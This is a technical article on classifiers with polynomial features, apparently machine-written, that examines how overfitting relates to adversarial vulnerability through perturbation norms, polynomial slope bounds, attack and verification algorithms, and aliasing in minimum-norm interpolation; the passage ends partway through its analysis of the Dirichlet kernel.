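# Overfitting and adversarial vulnerability in classifiers with polynomial features

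## Polynomial features, overfitting and adversarial error

Polynomial expansion replaces an input x with a longer vector φ(x) that contains powers and products of its coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. A classifier that could only draw straight boundaries in the original coordinates can then draw curved ones. It can also fit its training data more closely, which sometimes leads to overfitting, where the classifier learns peculiarities of the training sample that new data do not share.

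Even when a classifier labels an image correctly, deliberately chosen pixel changes that a person would barely notice often flip the label. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines an adversarial example as a correctly classified image that the network misclassifies after such a slight perturbation. It illustrates this with an image of a panda that, once perturbed, the network classifies as a wombat.

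Evidence is mixed on whether overfitting makes a classifier more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The hypothesis is that a flexible function bends to pass through its training points, and these bends leave misclassified inputs close to correctly classified ones. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) describe the evidence on whether large neural networks are easier to attack as contradictory. Testing the hypothesis requires separate definitions of overfitting and adversarial vulnerability.

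### Classifiers and expanded inputs

A binary classifier assigns one of two labels, +1 or −1, to an input x made of d numbers. The classifiers discussed here compute a real-valued score f(x) and return its sign. The inputs where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. If y is the true label, the product y·f(x) is positive exactly when the classifier is right.

Logistic regression has the simplest score, f(x) = w·x + b, where training sets the weight vector w and the offset b. The model reads the score as a probability, P(y = +1 | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), and training minimises the average over the examples of the loss

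log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))).

A score of zero gives a loss of about 0.69. A score of size 2 gives a loss of about 0.13 on the correct side and about 2.13 on the wrong side. The loss never reaches zero, so training can still lower it by making scores larger, even after every label is right.

A small neural network with one layer of intermediate units computes f(x) = v·a(Wx + c) + b, where W, c, v and b are learned and a is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each unit, often a(z) = max(0, z). The network thus learns its features, whereas polynomial expansion fixes them in advance. But if a squares its argument, the network's score is also a polynomial of degree 2 in x.

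Polynomial expansion leaves the learning rule alone and changes what goes into it. For two inputs and degree 2 the map is

(x1, x2) → (1, x1, x2, x1², x1x2, x2²),

the same example that appears in the documentation of scikit-learn's *PolynomialFeatures*, a tool in a widely used Python library. The degree, written k, is the largest total power in any one feature, so x1x2 has degree 2. Logistic regression on φ(x) has the score w·φ(x), with the constant feature doing the work of b. This score is linear in the weights and quadratic in x. With suitable weights it equals x1² + x2² − 1, whose boundary is a circle, and no weights on x1 and x2 alone can produce that.

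How many features are there? Each one is a product of powers of the d inputs, and its exponents add up to at most k. Hand the unused part of the degree to one dummy exponent, so that d + 1 exponents add up to exactly k. The features then correspond to the ways of sharing k units among d + 1 slots, of which there are

C(d + k, k) = (d + k)! / (d! k!).

A 28×28 grey-scale image has d = 784 pixels. Degree 1 gives 785 features including the constant, degree 2 gives 308,505, and degree 3 gives about 81 million. A kernel classifier doesn't have to compute these expanded vectors. It needs only the inner product of each pair, which after a fixed rescaling of the features equals (γ x·x′ + r)^k for constants γ and r. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) describe this method in *Training and Testing Low-degree Polynomial Data Mappings via Linear SVM*, but they mainly study training directly on the explicit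 features, which for degree 2 was much faster than kernel training on most of their data.

### Overfitting and capacity

Training error is the share of training examples that the classifier mislabels, and clean error is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it mislabels. Clean error minus training error is the generalization gap, the usual measure of overfitting. A classifier interpolates when it fits every training label exactly. This means zero training error if only the sign of its score f(x) matters, or f(x) = y at every training point if the score is fitted to the labels as numbers. With more features than examples, there are usually infinitely many weight vectors that fit the labels exactly, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them.

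The capacity of a model is how rich a set of functions it can fit. The number of parameters is a rough measure of capacity, so the feature count above is the obvious reason to worry about polynomial expansion. The scikit-learn documentation warns that high degrees can cause overfitting, but adding many polynomial features does not always reduce test accuracy. Chang and colleagues trained support vector machines, which are linear classifiers with a slightly different loss, to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Their version of the data had 752 inputs, which a degree-2 expansion turned into 283,881 features, nearly 24 for each of the 11,982 training images. Test accuracy rose from 96.82% to 99.29%.

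Part of the explanation is regularization, a penalty on large weights that steers training away from most of the functions the features allow. When Chang and colleagues switched to a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, accuracy was 99.50% with only 650 nonzero weights, so the total of 283,881 parameters is a poor description of that classifier.

The degree-2 map that was ample for the digits can be too simple for other data. On a data set of forest cover types with 54 inputs, it produces 1,540 features, against 464,810 training examples. Chang and colleagues measured 80.09% accuracy with this map, compared with 76.35% for a plain linear classifier and 96.08% for a Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many features.

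Whether a classifier has low or high capacity depends on the task and the sample size. A linear classifier on 784 inputs can fit any labelling of 785 points in general position (no accidental alignments), so it has high capacity for a few hundred such examples. With tens of thousands of examples and a curved true boundary, the same classifier has low capacity and cannot reduce even its training error to zero.

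### Perturbing the raw input

An adversary adds a change δ to the input, and a norm measures the size of δ. Two norms are common. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. A norm-bounded perturbation is a δ whose norm is at most a chosen bound ε.

A claim that a model is "less robust" is incomplete without the norm used to measure the attack. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on a 784-pixel image allows every pixel to change by 0.25 at once, which gives a total change of ℓ2 length 0.25 × √784 = 7. In the linear regression models of *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022), adding features can make a model more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks without making it more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks.

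In *It Is All About Data*, a survey, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways of measuring robustness. The first fixes ε and measures adversarial error, the share of test inputs for which some allowed perturbation causes misclassification. This includes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, since δ = 0 is always allowed. The second fixes the input x and measures the minimal perturbation, which is the distance from x to the nearest point that receives another label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) treated the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem of this second kind. For most classifiers, either kind of search can miss adversarial examples that exist, so a failed attack does not prove robustness, and an attack's success rate is only a lower bound on adversarial error.

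For a classifier with a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest adversarial perturbation can be computed without a search. To change the sign of the score, the perturbation must shift it by at least |f(x)|. Under the ℓ2 norm, the most efficient direction is along w, and the minimal perturbation has size |f(x)|/‖w‖2. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the adversary moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the minimal size is |f(x)|/‖w‖1, where ‖w‖1 is the sum of the absolute weights. For a nonlinear score, the Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over the domain, gives only a lower bound of |f(x)|/L.

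With polynomial features, the score is linear in φ(x) but not in x, so the linear formula |w·φ(x)|/‖w‖ gives a distance in feature space rather than the distance an adversary must move x. The adversary can change only x, and the expanded features change together as a result. At the point (1, 2), raising x1 by 0.1 turns (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 4) into (1, 1.1, 2, 1.21, 2.2, 4). The adversary cannot raise x1² to 1.21 without also changing x1. On a 28×28 image, the adversary controls 784 pixel values, which determine all 308,505 features.

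Distance in feature space can underestimate or overestimate a classifier's robustness to changes in its input, as two examples with a single input x show. First, let the score be x² + 0.01 and start at x = 0. An adversary who could change the feature x² independently of x would flip the label by lowering x² by slightly more than 0.01. But x² can't be negative for any real x, so no change to x flips the label. Now let the score be x² − 102.01 and start at x = 10. The boundary is at x = 10.1, so x has to change by only 0.1 to reach it, while x² has to change by 2.01. Vilucchio and colleagues find a similar discrepancy in a model where a classifier receives noisy linear features of hidden variables. The margin against attacks on the hidden variables can be larger or smaller than the margin against attacks on the features.

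Below, ε bounds the change to the raw input x. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains the classifier on the worst perturbation found for each example. This perturbation also applies to x, before the polynomial expansion.

### Three parts of adversarial error

Adding and subtracting the errors already defined gives an identity:

adversarial error = training error + (clean error − training error) + (adversarial error − clean error).

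The middle term is the generalization gap. The last term is the extra error that perturbation causes, which is never negative. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call it the boundary error, the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies within ε of the decision boundary. Overfitting concerns the generalization gap and adversarial vulnerability concerns the boundary error, and the identity does not require the two to grow together.

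Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST and measured a clean error of 1.6%. Under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the error rose to 99%. The worst perturbation of a linear score has an exact formula, so 99% is the true adversarial error rather than a lower bound from one attack. The perturbation accounts for 97.4 of the 99 percentage points, and the generalization gap accounts for at most the other 1.6, whatever the training error was.

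A classifier can also overfit without being vulnerable to small perturbations. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and every label, in training and in testing, is a fresh coin flip. A classifier trained on one example of each number memorises the labels and, where neighbouring labels differ, switches halfway between the two numbers. Its training error is zero and its expected clean error is 50%, which is severe overfitting. Yet a perturbation of size 0.1 never changes its prediction, so its boundary error is zero. A high-degree polynomial through the same ten points may instead cross zero right beside a training point. Any link between overfitting and vulnerability has to come from a mechanism like this, which makes the function that fits the sample also put its boundary close to the data.

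Classifiers with equal training error can differ in adversarial error. Zhang and colleagues show two decision boundaries fitted to the same points, both with zero training error. The boundary from adversarial training stays farther from the points and has lower error under perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues also construct a problem in which adversarial error occurs without overfitting. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between segments of length ε. The best possible classifier uses the true rule instead of fitting a sample, so its clean error is zero. Its adversarial error is 100%, because every input lies within ε of the other class, while a classifier that always answers "positive" has an adversarial error of 50%. But it is odd to call the best classifier vulnerable, or to count the perturbation as an attack, when the perturbation moves the input to a place where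 the other label is correct.

Vilucchio and colleagues deal with this by counting only consistent attacks, which are perturbations that leave the score of the true rule unchanged. The perfect classifier in the alternating problem then makes no errors. The error under consistent attacks can never exceed the ordinary adversarial error. It is deliberately conservative, because it excludes perturbations that change the true score but not the true label. For images and a small ε, researchers mostly assume that the true label survives and use the ordinary definition. That assumption needs checking whenever ε is large compared with the distance between the classes.

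The later paper *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (2021) plots the two kinds of error side by side as separate curves, including for Legendre polynomials, a basis of polynomial features.

Researchers have disagreed about the causes of adversarial examples since they began studying them. Some first attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little regularization, although Szegedy and colleagues doubted that overfitting to one model or one training sample fully explained them. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional input space is enough to produce them. Polynomial features are unusually well suited to studying this dispute, because raising k from 1 adds nonlinearity one degree at a time while the learning rule stays the same.

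## How polynomial features amplify small changes to the input

### The worst case for a linear score

At degree 1 the score is f(x) = w·x + b, and an adversary who adds δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, whatever x is. The logistic loss after the change is

log(1 + e^(−y·f(x) − y·w·δ)).

The logarithm and the exponential are both increasing functions, so the most damaging δ is the one that makes −y·w·δ as large as possible. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value that w·δ takes over all δ of size at most 1. With a budget of ε the largest value is ε‖w‖*, and the sign of y makes no difference, because −δ is allowed whenever δ is. The worst-case logistic loss is therefore

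log(1 + e^(−y·f(x) + ε‖w‖*)).

*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) derives this formula for every ℓp norm. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an earlier version for the ℓ∞ norm, but the printed formula has the wrong sign on the ε term when y = −1, so the attack would lower the loss.

The dual norm is ‖w‖2 when the budget measures δ in ℓ2 and ‖w‖1 when it measures δ in ℓ∞. These two norms also set the minimal perturbation of a linear score. For a positive example with score 1, w = (3, −4), and ε = 0.1, ‖w‖2 is 5 and ‖w‖1 is 7, so the attack lowers the score to 0.5 under ℓ2 and to 0.3 under ℓ∞. The loss rises from 0.31 to 0.47 under ℓ2 and to 0.55 under ℓ∞.

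In the ℓ∞ case, a linear score can be fragile in high dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if d weights have average magnitude m, the worst perturbation shifts the score by εmd, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. With 784 pixels, weights of magnitude 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 9.8. If the same pixel changes had random signs, the score would typically shift by only about 0.35, because most of the contributions would cancel.

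### The gradient of a polynomial score

With polynomial features the score is f(x) = w·φ(x), and its sensitivity to x depends on how fast each feature changes. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of φ, with one row for each feature and one column for each input. The chain rule gives the input gradient

∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀw.

For the two-input map (1, x1, x2, x1², x1x2, x2²), the column of the Jacobian J for x1 is (0, 1, 0, 2x1, x2, 0), and the column for x2 is (0, 0, 1, 0, x1, 2x2). The weights (−1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) give the circle score x1² + x2² − 1, whose gradient is (2x1, 2x2). A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, but this gradient grows with distance from the origin, from (2, 4) at the point (1, 2) to (20, 40) at (10, 20).

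For 784 pixels and degree 3, the feature map's Jacobian J has about 81 million rows, but a polynomial kernel classifier can compute its gradient without storing J. Its score is Σ αi(γ xi·x + r)^k + b, where the xi are training examples and the αi are learned coefficients. The gradient of the score is Σ αi kγ(γ xi·x + r)^(k−1) xi, which requires only the training examples and their inner products with x.

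The gradient describes very small changes. For a larger change, expand the power:

(x + δ)^k = x^k + k·x^(k−1)·δ + [k(k−1)/2]·x^(k−2)·δ² + … + δ^k.

When an input x changes by δ, the feature x^k changes by k·x^(k−1)·δ, the first-order change that the gradient captures, plus higher-order terms in δ. At x = 1 and δ = 0.1, the square rises by 0.21, close to the first-order prediction of 0.2. The fifth power rises by 0.61 against a prediction of 0.5, and the twentieth power by 5.73 against a prediction of 2. A product of two inputs also has a higher-order term, since (x1 + δ1)(x2 + δ2) contains δ1δ2, which is zero unless both inputs change.

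Raising x to a power can also shrink a perturbation. At x = 0, the same change of 0.1 moves x⁵ by only 0.00001. So a score's sensitivity at a given input depends on the weights and the value of x as well as the degree.

### How steep a polynomial can be

Multiplying a score by a constant can make it steeper, so to compare degrees fairly, consider polynomials in one input that stay between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1]. Markov's inequality, which A. A. Markov proved in 1890, limits the slope of such a polynomial of degree k to at most k² anywhere on the interval. *Bernstein- and Markov-type inequalities* (Kalmykov, Nagy and Totik, 2021) presents it alongside Bernstein's bound on the slope at x, k/√(1 − x²), which is much tighter away from the endpoints. For degree 5, Bernstein's bound is 5 at the centre of the interval and reaches Markov's 25 only within about 0.02 of an endpoint.

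The polynomials that attain Markov's bound are the Chebyshev polynomials, up to a constant factor of size 1, and they attain it only at x = ±1, according to *On the Markov extremal problem in the L²-norm* (2021). The Chebyshev polynomial Tk satisfies Tk(cos θ) = cos(kθ), and for degree 5 it is

T5(x) = 16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x.

The linear score x and the Chebyshev polynomial T5 both equal 1 at x = 1, and both stay between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1]. The linear score has slope 1 and changes sign at x = 0, so the input must move by 1 to flip the label. The higher-degree score T5 has slope 25 at x = 1 and changes sign at x = cos(π/10) ≈ 0.951, so a move of about 0.049, roughly 20 times smaller, is enough.

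| Degree k | Slope of Tk at x = 1 | Distance from x = 1 to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.293 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.012 |

Among polynomials of degree k that stay between −1 and 1 on the interval and equal 1 at x = 1, none has a boundary closer to that point than Tk. A sharper inequality in the survey by Kalmykov and colleagues implies that θ must change by at least π/(2k) before such a polynomial p(cos θ) can fall from 1 to 0. Starting from x = 1, x must therefore move by at least 1 − cos(π/(2k)), which is exactly the distance for Tk. Near the middle of the interval, the same change in θ moves x much farther. For example, T4 also equals 1 at x = 0, but its boundary is 0.383 away there, compared with 0.076 at x = 1.

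These distances show what is possible at a given degree, but the data and the learning rule determine which polynomial training selects. A degree-5 classifier can also produce the linear score x by setting its other weights to zero. T5 needs weights of 16, −20 and 5, and the corresponding terms almost cancel at x = 1.

*The Gaussian Surface Area and Noise Sensitivity of Degree-d Polynomials* (Kane, 2009) bounds how much of the data lies near the boundary when the input's coordinates are independent standard Gaussian variables. For small enough ε, the share of inputs within ℓ2 distance ε of a degree-k boundary is at most about 0.8kε, however many coordinates the input has. The proof moves the input around a circle of equally typical inputs. A degree-k polynomial changes sign at most 2k times around the circle, which limits how often a short move can cross the boundary. The share of Gaussian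 inputs near the boundary therefore grows at most in proportion to k, whereas the worst slope at an endpoint grows as k².

Growth in proportion to k can still be serious. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) uses the sign of a product of many coordinates as its example of a fragile polynomial classifier. The label flips when any one coordinate crosses zero. With 100 Gaussian coordinates, about 55% of inputs have at least one coordinate within 0.01 of zero, so a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.01 can flip their labels, although a typical input has length 10. For a linear classifier with its boundary through the origin, 0.8% of inputs are that close to the boundary.

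### Why a large gradient does not prove vulnerability

Multiplying every weight by ten, including the offset, changes the score from f(x) to 10f(x). The sign is the same everywhere, so the decision boundary does not move. Minimal perturbations, clean error and adversarial error are unchanged, but the gradient is ten times as large.

Multiplying the weights by ten does change the loss. In the linear example with w = (3, −4) and score 1, the worst perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 lowers the score to −0.5 and raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.97. With the weights multiplied by ten, the same perturbation lowers the score from 10 to −5 and raises the loss from almost zero to 5.01. The loss under attack is about five times as high as before, though the attack flips the same label. With a budget of 0.1, the attack cannot flip the label at either scale, and multiplying the weights by ten lowers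 the loss under attack from 0.47 to 0.007. So a difference in adversarial loss between two classifiers may reflect only the size of their scores. This matters for logistic regression, where training can keep increasing the size of the scores.

A better measure divides the score by the gradient. Setting the first-order approximation f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ equal to zero gives a minimal perturbation of roughly

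|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖*.

Multiplying all the weights by ten scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so the ratio does not change. For T5 at x = 1, the estimate is 1/25 = 0.04, close to the true value of 0.049.

The ratio can still be a poor estimate of the distance to the boundary when the gradient changes between x and the boundary. At x = 1 the score x⁵ has slope 5, so the estimate is 0.2. But x⁵ has the same sign as x, so the boundary is at zero and the true distance is 1. Raising the degree from 1 to 5 makes this score five times as steep at x = 1 without making the classifier any less robust. For the circle score x1² + x2² − 1, the estimate at (1, 2) is 0.89 and the true distance is 1.24. At (0.1, 0), inside the circle, the estimate is 4.95 and the true distance is 0.9. At the centre the gradient is zero, so the estimate is infinite, but the true distance is 1.

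### Input ranges and feature scaling

Markov's bound of k² applies to the interval [−1, 1]. On [a, b] the bound becomes 2k²/(b − a), so a degree-5 polynomial that stays between −1 and 1 on [0, 1] can have slope 50. Rescaling the inputs to [0, 1] halves the distance to the boundary, to about 0.024 for T5 and 0.5 for the linear score. On a grey scale from 0 to 255, the distances are 6.2 and 127.5 grey levels. The ratio between them remains about 20 because only the units have changed. However, rescaling the inputs without rescaling ε changes the strength of the attack.

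Many practitioners instead standardise each input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 32% of values from a Gaussian distribution then lie outside [−1, 1], where Markov's inequality does not apply and polynomials can grow very fast. At x = 2, T5 reaches 362 and its slope is 1,045, about 42 times the slope at x = 1. But the nearest boundary is 1.05 away, compared with 0.049 at x = 1, so a change must be about 21 times larger to cross it, even though the gradient alone would make the input at x = 2 look far more vulnerable. Other polynomials can change sign outside the interval, so safety there depends on where their roots lie.

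Scaling a feature after expansion doesn't change the classifier's robustness if its weight is adjusted to compensate. For example, dividing x² by 10 and multiplying its weight by 10 leaves the score the same function of x. But if training penalizes large weights, the larger weight incurs a larger penalty, so training may select a different function. Scaling the inputs before expansion also changes the relative size of the features. A pixel value of 255 has a cube of about 16.6 million, while a pixel value scaled to 1 has a cube of 1.

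### Finding the worst perturbation

For a linear score, the worst perturbation has a closed form in any norm. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives it for logistic regression. Under ℓ2 it is −εyw/‖w‖2, and under ℓ∞ it is −εy·sign(w), where the sign is taken of each weight separately.

At degree 2 the Taylor expansion stops after the quadratic term, so

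f(x + δ) = f(x) + g·δ + δᵀAδ

holds exactly, where g is the gradient at x and A is half the matrix of second derivatives. To attack a positive example under ℓ2, the adversary minimises this expression over all δ with ‖δ‖2 ≤ ε. Optimisation researchers call this a trust-region problem. It is not convex in general, because the score may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and a search that only moves downhill can stop in the wrong place. Even so, the best δ solves the linear equations (2A + λI)δ = −g for some number λ ≥ 0 that leaves 2A + λI with no negative eigenvalues. A search over λ can therefore replace a search over hundreds of inputs. The awkward case is one where g has no component along the direction in which the score curves down most, since the equations then leave the move in that direction undetermined.

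In *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems*, Hazan and Koren (2014) reduced the trust region problem to a series of eigenvalue computations, an approach that also handles the hard case. For a fixed accuracy, the running time is nearly proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the matrix A, which is at most 614,656 for a 784-pixel image. It is therefore realistic to evaluate a degree-2 classifier exactly under ℓ2 attack.

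Degree 3 is much harder. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025) describes a reduction by Nesterov that turns each instance of the maximum independent set problem into the maximisation of a cubic polynomial over a sphere. The independent set problem is to find the largest set of nodes in a network with no links between them. It is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time and most computer scientists believe that none can. *New SDP Roundings and Certifiable Approximation for Cubic Optimization* (2023) cites an approximation algorithm for cubics on the sphere. The algorithm's guarantee loosens as the square root of the number of inputs (28 for 784 pixels, before constants), so it is rarely tight enough to determine whether a score changes sign.

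Hardness results concern the worst instances, and some high-degree problems are easy. With one input, a computer can find all the roots of the polynomial and pick the nearest one at which the sign changes. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, extend this idea to several inputs. At the nearest boundary point z, the line from x to z is parallel to the gradient, so z satisfies

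z − x + λ∇f(z) = 0 and f(z) = 0.

These are d + 1 polynomial equations in d + 1 unknowns. The method starts from a system with known solutions, gradually deforms it into this one while tracking every complex solution, and keeps the nearest real solution. By a standard bound, there are at most k^(d+1) isolated solutions. For degree 3, that is 177,147 with 10 inputs and more than 10 billion with 20. The actual number depends on the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is a sphere, there are only two solutions for almost any x, the nearest and farthest points on the sphere, in any number of dimensions. Alexandr and colleagues therefore measure how hard a classifier is to verify by the typical number of complex solutions.

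Another exact approach divides the allowed region into smaller boxes. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) uses a gradient attack to search each box for a point where the label flips. It also computes a lower bound on the margin, using a simpler function that never exceeds the true margin. If the bound is positive, the box is safe and the algorithm discards it. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the box along its widest side and checks the smaller boxes the same way. The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of input variables.

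For larger problems, most experimenters use gradient attacks. Each step expands x into φ(x), computes J(x)ᵀw, and moves x a short way in the direction that lowers the correct label's score. If x is then outside the perturbation budget, the attack moves it back inside. Recomputing φ at each step keeps the features consistent with a real input. Like other searches, a gradient attack gives only a lower bound on adversarial error.

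A polynomial in one input is enough to defeat it. Let

f(x) = (1 − x³)(1 + x/3),

start at x = 0, where the score is 1, and allow moves of up to 1.5. The nearest boundary point is x = 1. But the slope at zero is +1/3, so lowering the score means moving left. An attack with small steps stops at a local minimum near x = −0.36, where the score is still 0.92. A single full step to x = −1.5 does worse and raises the score to 2.19. If the attack instead starts from random points in the allowed interval, about 40% of the starts lead to the boundary, so a few restarts solve this problem. In hundreds of dimensions there is no such assurance.

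DeepFool, a popular attack for estimating minimal perturbations, repeatedly moves the input to where the linear approximation of the score is zero. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) examines why the attack can miss the smallest perturbation. In the example above, DeepFool's first jump from x = 0 lands exactly on the farther boundary point, x = −3, and gives a distance of 3 instead of 1. For T5 at x = 1, DeepFool works well and gets within 0.0004 of the boundary in two jumps.

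Large scores can also make a gradient attack fail numerically. The gradient of the logistic loss contains the factor 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))). For a correct score of 362, such as T5 at x = 2, this factor is about 10^(−157). Single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero, so the attack leaves the input unchanged. Using the gradient of the score instead avoids the problem.

### Guarantees for polynomial threshold functions

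A polynomial threshold function is a classifier that returns the sign of a polynomial, so every classifier of the form sign(w·φ(x)) is one. In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) asked what a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee about such classifiers under ℓ∞ perturbations. At degree 1, a closed form gives the worst perturbation. At degree 2, finding it is NP-hard, unlike in the ℓ2 case, because the allowed region is a cube with 2^d corners.

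The algorithm for degree 2 gains speed by allowing perturbations larger than ε. With high probability, it either finds an adversarial perturbation of size at most Cε√(log d), for some constant C, or certifies that none of size ε exists. For an image with 784 pixels (d = 784), √(log d) is about 2.6.

The algorithm replaces each coordinate change δi with a vector ui of length at most ε, and adds a reference vector u0 of length 1. The inner product ui·uj replaces the product δiδj, and ui·u0 replaces δi. The resulting problem is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently. Ordinary perturbations are the special case where every ui lies along u0, so the relaxed adversary is at least as strong as the real one. If the relaxed adversary cannot flip the label, this proves that no allowed perturbation of the input can.

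If the relaxed adversary succeeds, the algorithm has to turn the adversary's vectors back into numbers. It keeps the part of each ui along u0 and replaces the remaining part with that part's inner product with a random Gaussian vector. On average, this preserves all the products and therefore the quadratic score. Individual coordinates can exceed ε, but the largest of d Gaussian values is rarely more than a constant multiple of √(log d) times their standard deviation, which gives the extra factor. Any significant improvement on this factor would also improve the best known algorithm for the much-studied problem of maximising a quadratic over inputs of ±1.

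Awasthi and colleagues then turned the attack into a learning algorithm. For a fixed perturbation, requiring an example to keep its correct label puts a linear constraint on the weights w. The algorithm chooses weights, runs the attack to find a perturbation that violates a constraint, and adjusts the weights. If some degree-2 classifier has zero adversarial error at budget ε, then given enough examples, the algorithm finds a degree-2 classifier with low adversarial error at a budget smaller than ε by a factor of order √(log d). For linear classifiers, the budget does not shrink.

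Under a standard assumption of complexity theory (NP ≠ RP), no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a degree-2 classifier with adversarial error below 25% at the full budget ε, even when one with zero adversarial error exists. Without an adversary, a linear program can find a degree-2 classifier that fits separable training data in polynomial time. Moving from degree 1 to degree 2 can therefore make robust training harder for a reason unrelated to overfitting. Even when a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, finding it may take too long.

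A related semidefinite attack on neural networks shows how much gradient attacks can miss. Awasthi and colleagues adversarially trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The new attack flipped 297 of 300 test images that a standard gradient attack had flipped, and 244 of 800 (about 30%) that had survived it. It tried only the class with the second-highest score for each image, so the 30% figure underestimates how many were vulnerable. Solving one semidefinite program took about 200 seconds, compared with a fraction of a second for a typical gradient attack on a network of this size. Unlike the attack on degree-2 polynomials, this one had no proven guarantee.

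More recent work builds the certificate into the polynomial that training produces. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, add one extra input a to the polynomial, giving Q(x, a), and require Q to increase with a at least as fast as it can change with x:

‖∇xQ(x, a)‖2 ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Suppose x moves a distance of at most r while a falls from r to 0. Moving x increases Q by no more than lowering a decreases it, so Q(x + δ, 0) ≤ Q(x, r) for every δ of length at most r. The same argument with −r gives a lower limit. Two evaluations of Q therefore bound the score over the whole ball, without a search for the worst δ. In practice, the algorithm enforces the condition approximately, on average over the inputs, and then smooths the polynomial so that the limits hold well enough.

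For Gaussian inputs, Lange and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier is nearly as accurate as the best classifier with few inputs near its boundary, and that it also has few such inputs, up to a constant factor. Ordinary polynomial regression matches this accuracy, but it can return a polynomial with a large share of inputs close to its boundary even when a robust classifier would fit the data equally well.

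## Why exact fitting creates errors beside the training points

Even with correct labels, training can select a fragile classifier when a perfectly robust one fits the data equally well. In *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (2021), Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai construct a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a single number between −1 and 1, and the true label is +1 everywhere. The n training points are evenly spaced, 2/n apart, and all labeled +1. The constant score f(x) = 1 fits them, and no perturbation of the input can make it wrong.

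The design excludes several common explanations for adversarial examples. There is no label noise, the input has only one dimension, the model can represent the true rule, and the adversary can change only x. Any vulnerability must therefore come from how training selects one of the exact fits.

The B features are a constant and the waves sin(πx), cos(πx), sin(2πx), cos(2πx) and so on, instead of powers of x, with B much larger than n. Waves keep the algebra exact, and a later experiment in the same paper replaces them with polynomials. The learning rule is the minimum-norm interpolator, with a penalty that favours the constant feature over the others.

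### Aliasing

If four training points lie at −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the waves cos(4πx), cos(8πx) and cos(12πx) all equal 1 at every point. Between the points the waves fall to −1, but the training data don't show this. Signal-processing engineers call functions that agree at every sampled point aliases of one another. Aliasing can also make a spinning fan look still under a strobe light.

For an even number n of evenly spaced points, the aliases of the constant are cos(nπx), cos(2nπx), cos(3nπx) and so on. About B/(2n) of them are among the features. Call their number N, the weight on the constant a, and the weights on the aliases b1 to bN. At a training point each of these functions equals 1, so the fit is exact whenever

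a + b1 + … + bN = 1.

The remaining waves average zero over the training points. They cannot help to fit constant labels, so the minimum-norm interpolator gives them no weight.

Many weight vectors satisfy this equation, including the correct one with a = 1. But a squared norm makes it cheaper to spread weight than to concentrate it. A weight of 1 on a single feature costs 1, while weights of 0.01 on each of a hundred features cost 0.01 in total. To favour the constant, divide its cost by a number r, so that training minimises

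a²/r + b1² + … + bN².

The solution is a = r/(r + N) for the constant and 1/(r + N) for each alias. The constant has r times the weight of any one alias, but there are N aliases. If r is 10 and N is 1,000, the constant has only about 1% of the total weight.

*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the signal "bleeding" into its aliases. The paper also points out that aliases dilute label noise in the same way, which can make an exact fit of noisy data much less harmful on average.

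### Peaks and dips

Adding up N equally weighted waves gives a standard function called the Dirichlet kernel. Scaled to equal 1 at the training points, it is

K(x) = sin((N + ½)nπx) / ((2N + 1) sin(nπx/2)),

and the learned score becomes

f(x) = s + (1 − s)K(x), where s = a − b/2

and b is the weight on each alias. The number s is roughly the part of the constant that survives.

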